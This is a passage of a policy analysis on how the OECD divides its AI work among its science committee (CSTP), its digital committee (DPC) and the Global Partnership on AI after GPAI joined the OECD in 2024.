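- **Strategic intelligence.** Governments should look for early signs of important technologies, judge how urgent the policy concerns are, and then study possible risks and futures in more detail.
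- **Stakeholder engagement.** The public and affected groups should take part early, without letting the loudest interests dominate.
- **Agile regulation.** Regulators should test rules on a small scale, revise them often, and use standards and codes of conduct alongside laws.
- **International co-operation.** Countries should share evidence and develop common principles and technical standards.

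The framework is a method for any new technology, while the AI Recommendation contains principles only for AI. The two could overlap, since a government that used the framework for AI would have to choose values and rules that the Recommendation already covers. The framework is only a policy paper, but the OECD expected it to guide discussions in the Global Forum on Technology and possibly future legal instruments.

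OECD staff used the framework in a quantum primer that the digital committee (DPC) approved, examining how quantum technologies might strengthen or weaken the framework's values. They also used it for a later report on synthetic biology, AI and automation. According to the OECD, the European Commission was an early adopter of the framework in its research policy.

### CSTP's evaluation

In November 2023, five months before the ministerial meeting, the Council received an evaluation of CSTP. The evaluators gave the committee the same ratings for relevance, effectiveness and product quality that CDEP had received in 2021, but rated its functioning "satisfactory", one grade below CDEP's.

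The evaluators found high demand from other OECD committees to work with CSTP. They thought the committee needed a clear approach to these requests, including priority subjects for collaboration. But none of their nine formal recommendations dealt with this. The OECD's summary of the evaluation shows that the recommendation on collaboration concerned other international organisations.

The evaluators advised CSTP to clarify BNCT's objectives and fields, and adjust them if necessary. Some governments valued parts of the working party's work highly, but eight years after its creation it still lacked a clear identity and vision that its members accepted, and few officials travelled from national capitals to its meetings. As CSTP had no working party for AI alone, BNCT's weakness probably made it harder for the committee to set out its own role in AI governance.

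CSTP influenced policy mainly through its work on a few subjects other than AI: research statistics, tax incentives for research, reviews of national innovation systems, and policies that direct innovation towards a chosen goal. The evaluators did not mention AI in their executive summary. They found that STIP Compass, which includes CSTP's data on AI policy, and some of the committee's legal instruments had a less explicit effect.

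### The Secretary-General's plan for digital policy

In his 12 April 2024 note to the Council, the Secretary-General treated coordination as a digital policy issue. More and more committees were working on digital subjects, and he wanted a permanent way to coordinate them rather than more temporary projects like Going Digital.

He proposed a task force of directors, which he would chair with support from the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. The directors would review digital work and its funding across the organisation and make sure its findings and advice were consistent. He also suggested a yearly update to the Council with an inventory of digital work, and a regular forum on a major digital subject. The OECD had already made such inventories for AI in September 2023 and March 2024.

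The Secretary-General suggested that OECD.AI could become the central hub for all of the organisation's AI work, with each relevant directorate in charge of its own space on the site. Staff who supported CSTP already belonged to the same directorate as the observatory's staff, so the change would have mattered more for subjects such as health and education. A shared website would not have changed which committee could approve a paper or propose a standard.

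CSTP had a small place in the plan. The Secretary-General said the DPC had "set the course" for the OECD's work on the digital economy, and named CSTP only in a footnote listing 23 bodies that had contributed to Going Digital. His list of areas where countries needed more guidance on using AI included education, finance, health and tax administration, but not scientific research. He had revised the note after comments from the Council and the DPC, and did not mention any from CSTP.

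The note ends with a draft conclusion in which the Council would approve the document and agree to make it public. The OECD's version does not record a decision, and it is unclear whether the Council approved the plan or the task force met.

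## GPAI joins the OECD, and the division of work since July 2024

In July 2024, less than three months after the Secretary-General's note on digital policy, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) joined the OECD's work on AI. This brought in six non-OECD countries and a new body that approves its own reports. The DPC now shared general AI policy with GPAI, while CSTP continued to work on AI in science.

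### Why GPAI joined

France and Canada announced GPAI in 2019 and launched it in 2020 with fifteen founding members, including India, Japan, the United States and the European Union. They wanted policymakers and AI experts to work together more closely. The OECD hosted GPAI's Secretariat from the start, but GPAI had its own members, ministerial meetings and experts.

The hosting agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members tried to negotiate a new one that year but failed, for reasons not given in GPAI's concept note on the merger (GPAI, 2024). They extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024 and set up a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a lasting solution.

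On 7 March 2024 the group presented two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its Secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the joint partnership the same day. Members wanted to keep GPAI's identity, include more countries and stay close to the experts.

The merger also saved money, because one Secretariat would replace two that overlapped. Members had been contributing EUR 54,000 a year to GPAI's Secretariat. Under the new terms, OECD countries would pay through the organisation's core budget, and other members would pay EUR 20,000.

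The Executive Council approved the final terms on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment. GPAI's ministers announced the partnership at their meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. In the New Delhi Declaration, GPAI (2024) promised all members an equal part in decisions, whether or not they belonged to the OECD. The partnership began with 44 countries: the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

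The OECD's announcement (2024) said the partnership would connect AI research with policy and help it reach more countries. India wanted a wider membership for its own reasons. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025) reports that Abhishek Singh of India's electronics ministry told a forum in June 2025 that a few companies in a few countries held the real power in AI, and that he wanted developing countries to have a say in decisions. Yoichi Iida, who chaired the DPC, moderated the discussion.

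### How the partnership works

GPAI has three governing bodies and a network of experts. Its Council is separate from the OECD Council.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI Council | Ministers from member countries | Sets the general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | All member countries | Approves the work programme and reports, and decides on new members |
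| Steering Group | Some member countries, the EU, outside groups and experts | Prepares proposals between Plenary meetings but cannot make decisions |
| Expert community | More than 500 specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society | Gives advice and works on projects |

The Plenary meets twice a year and decides by consensus, so one country can hold up a report. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community can join the discussion but do not take part in the decision.

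A typical report starts with an outline that the Secretariat writes with the experts. The Steering Group and the Plenary comment on the outline, the Secretariat drafts the full text, and the Plenary approves and declassifies it. The OECD then publishes the report with both organisations' logos.

The expert community combines GPAI's former expert group with ONE AI, the digital committee's network of advisers. Three research centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo, funded by their own governments, also have seats on the Steering Group. The centres and other experts can run projects outside the approved programme if they use a separate, related brand and pay for the work themselves. Members have three weeks to comment on each proposal. A report under the related brand may therefore never have gone to the Plenary for approval.

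Members outside the OECD have the same rights in the partnership as OECD members. Singapore, for example, is co-chairing it with Korea in 2026. New members need the agreement of all existing members and must adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation, take an active role in responsible AI and be able to nominate experts, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* page. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries.

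This equality is limited because most of the Secretariat's money comes from the OECD's core budget. If all eight members from outside the OECD pay the EUR 20,000 fee, their fees total EUR 160,000 a year. The partnership approves its own budget, but it becomes part of the overall OECD budget, which the OECD Council adopts without those eight countries.

### How far the DPC owns GPAI

AIGO, the DPC's working party on AI governance, had a strong position during the transition. The Slovak Republic, which chaired AIGO, was to co-chair the Plenary with India for the rest of 2024. The first Steering Group was to combine GPAI's five-member steering committee with AIGO's Bureau of 13 countries and the EU. All the governments in the combined group except India and Serbia were already in AIGO's Bureau.

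These arrangements were temporary. The Plenary met in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024, according to Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024). Under the agreed terms, it was to choose the next year's Steering Group at its autumn meeting and to choose its own chairs every year after that. The terms reserve no seats for AIGO's officers.

The partnership's Plenary develops its own work programme and approves and declassifies its own work. The concept note does not require the DPC to approve that work as well. The partnership is therefore independent of the committee in these two respects, although it relies on OECD staff and money.

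The DPC has much more authority over legal instruments than the Plenary. The concept note lists reports, guidance and frameworks among the Plenary's products, but it gives the Plenary no right to propose an OECD Recommendation. The DPC proposed the AI Recommendation and still reports to the OECD Council on it. GPAI's members base their partnership on that Recommendation, which the Plenary has no stated power to change.

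The OECD paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published in February 2026, is an example of this in practice. It covers AI agents, which act with some autonomy to reach a goal, and systems in which several agents work together. Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the OECD's AI division prepared it using the AI Recommendation's definition of an AI system. They presented it at the Plenary in November 2025, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. Sixteen national delegations contributed, including Brazil, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which had not yet joined GPAI.

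The paper's document code, DSTI/DPC/GPAI(2025)/18/FINAL, contains the initials of both the DPC and GPAI. This is better evidence that the two bodies share staff and procedures than that GPAI sits under the DPC, because a paper that the DPC and the industry committee both approved in the same month has a similar code, and the industry committee does not report to the DPC.

AIGO probably still exists alongside the Plenary. In the concept note, GPAI set a fee rule for countries that also take part in AIGO, so its members expected the working party to continue. An OECD web page still describes AIGO as directing the DPC's programme on AI, but the page is undated and presents GPAI as an outside organisation, so it may predate the merger. It is unclear whether AIGO's mandate has changed since July 2024, or how the working party and the Plenary decide which of them takes a subject.

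Their work certainly overlaps. AIGO's tasks include tracking national AI policies, supervising data for the OECD.AI observatory and developing tools to help governments apply the AI Principles. At the GPAI Council's meeting on 20 February 2026, ministers discussed very similar projects, according to the co-chairs' summary by GPAI (2026):

- more policy tracking on OECD.AI, and live data on computing capacity and AI investment;
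- the reporting system for the Hiroshima AI Process, under which AI companies explain how they follow a voluntary code of conduct;
- further analysis of AI agents;
- a larger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI;
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI;
- studies of AI in agriculture and other priority sectors.

Since one Secretariat supports both bodies, it can do this work once and take it to whichever body needs to discuss it. Some results have appeared under GPAI's name. The OECD released the first version of the policy toolkit under the partnership, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), an OECD study based on interviews with organisations that develop or use AI agents, is listed under both GPAI and the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation.

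### CSTP's place outside the partnership

CSTP has no formal role in GPAI under the published terms. The concept note does not mention the committee, and neither the Plenary nor the Steering Group has a seat for another OECD committee. None of the projects in the February 2026 summary was specifically about AI in scientific research, although researchers could use the data on computing capacity.

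Scientists take part through the expert community. Members can also nominate national AI institutes, which may be public research organisations, to work with the partnership. Governments can send research officials, and in Korea one ministry covers both science and digital technology. Its minister co-chaired the February meeting with Singapore's minister for digital development. These people represent their countries or institutes, so CSTP cannot rely on them to present its position.

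CSTP is also linked to the digital side through OECD staff. Before the merger, Alistair Nolan, who now handles CSTP's work on AI for science, presented plans for a workshop to ONE AI's group on the future of AI, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). Both sides are still in the same directorate, but by June 2025 AI policy and emerging digital technologies were in one division and CSTP's staff were in another.

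A more formal link may exist through Thriving with AI, a horizontal project that includes the February 2026 paper on agents. PPC Land's account does not name the committees involved. CSTP contributed to the earlier Going Digital project, which makes its participation plausible but does not establish it.

### AI in CSTP's 2025 Outlook

CSTP published its own advice on AI while the partnership was taking shape. On 19 September 2025 it approved the *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook 2025*, a review of research and innovation policy in OECD countries and other large economies. CSTP delegates had discussed the work at meetings in November 2024 and April 2025, and the Science and Technology Policy Division coordinated the drafting (OECD, 2025).

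The Outlook covers AI mainly in a chapter on technology convergence, where separate fields combine to produce new tools and products. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a well-known example from biology. The chapter draws on the work of the Space Forum and of BNCT, CSTP's working party on converging technologies. BNCT's broad remit, which CSTP's evaluators had found unclear in 2023, was useful here because convergence involves several fields.

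OECD staff explained the chapter's policy points at a workshop in Tokyo in February 2026. According to the OECD slides, governments could:

- bring computer scientists together with engineers, mathematicians and other researchers on ambitious shared programmes;
- pay for research where AI needs a breakthrough before scientists can make more use of it;
- support open platforms that track which AI models work best for which scientific problems;
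- develop specialised tools for teams of people and AI systems;
- require some funding applicants to study how AI affects scientists' daily work, careers and training.

Some of this advice goes back to CSTP's 2023 report on AI in science. The advice about funding applicants is more specific than before, because it would make studying AI's effects on scientists a condition in calls for proposals.

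Another chapter of the Outlook discusses how governments increasingly treat research as part of national and economic security. The slides list AI and quantum technology as fields where basic research is hard to separate from its applications. For CSTP, AI is therefore partly a question of which foreign partners scientists may work with and what they may share. The AI Recommendation gives little guidance on that question because it encourages international co-operation in general terms.

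CSTP also uses AI to collect evidence. Its statistical experts have a database of 2.1 million publicly funded research projects from 19 OECD countries and the European Union, worth about USD 1.5 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. They use AI to sort the projects by subject, including AI research. CSTP can then compare how much governments spend on AI research, a subject that the AI Recommendation also covers.

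### Workshops and generative AI

In the same slides, the OECD listed three projects on AI in science for 2025 and 2026. One is a series of three workshops with the European Commission, on materials science, dangerous uses of scientific AI, and AI for policymaking.

The online materials workshop on 16 December 2025 covered automated laboratories, future AI systems and whether new materials matter much if companies cannot mass-produce them. The organisers also planned to ask whether countries should share the cost of very ambitious AI projects on advanced materials, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *EC-OECD workshop* (2025). TU Dresden's *Shape Next Generation Horizon Europe / FP10* (2025), an invitation to researchers, said the answers could influence FP10, the EU's next research programme. CSTP's work could therefore affect EU research spending without going through the OECD Council.

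The other two workshops are closer to the work of other committees. One is on dual-use applications, which can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes, and the DPC dealt with the misuse of AI when it revised the AI Recommendation in 2024. The other is on policymaking. The Public Governance Committee normally handles governments' use of AI, but CSTP's workshop focuses more narrowly on policy for science and technology.

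The second project reviews large public programmes that use AI for science. Examples include the US government's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025; China's plans for public investment; and the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group that builds large AI models for research. The review updates CSTP's earlier work.

The third project, on generative AI in research, is the most directly connected with rules. OECD staff planned to examine what large language models can do as research tools and whether their perceived threats are real. They also planned to look at policies specific to these models and at possible standards and "guardrails" for researchers' use of them. In 2023 CSTP had left such questions open because the technology was so new.

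The February slides describe all three projects as current work and give no findings. They also list CSTP's frontier subjects, which include "AI for science" but not general AI policy. This matches the division that the AI Recommendation had established in practice.

### Who does what on AI

Other OECD committees and directorates also work on AI in their own fields. The Public Governance Committee commented on a draft of *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (Ubaldi and Zapata, 2024), a report on how governments use AI. The education directorate is preparing an international test of students' understanding of media and AI, described in the OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy*. The OECD's research on AI and jobs has become prominent enough for a Council of Europe committee to examine it in a September 2026 report, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of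 artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026).

A rule on language models in publicly funded research would fall near the boundary between CSTP's work and the DPC's. Suppose governments wanted researchers to disclose when they had used a language model to write a grant application or analyse their results. They would most likely start with CSTP, since it already has a project on the subject and research funding agencies attend its Global Science Forum. If governments only wanted advice, CSTP could approve the text itself.

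The OECD Council would have to adopt a Recommendation. CSTP could propose one, as it did for neurotechnology, but the DPC would have good reason to ask to be involved, because the text would probably use the DPC's definition of an AI system and deal with privacy and accountability, which the AI Principles already cover. The two committees could propose it together, as they and the Public Governance Committee did with the data-sharing Recommendation in 2021.

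GPAI's Plenary could also publish guidance on the subject, with India, Brazil and Singapore taking part as equals. But this guidance would not be an OECD legal instrument, and the Plenary has no special connection with research funders.

The table shows the position at the end of 2026.

| Subject | Who can propose a Recommendation | Who directs the work | Who approves papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI policy and the AI Principles | DPC | AIGO, for the DPC | DPC |
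| GPAI's work programme | The 2024 terms give GPAI no such power | GPAI Plenary, with general direction from ministers | GPAI Plenary |
| AI in scientific research | CSTP | CSTP | CSTP |
| Other emerging technologies that use AI | CSTP for neurotechnology; unclear for some others | CSTP, mainly through BNCT, and the Global Forum on Technology | CSTP, the DPC or both |
| AI in employment, education and public services | Probably the committee for each subject | Probably the same committee, with its own directorate | Probably the same committee |
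| A rule on language models in publicly funded research | CSTP, alone or with the DPC | CSTP, building on its generative AI project | CSTP for advice; both committees for a joint proposal |
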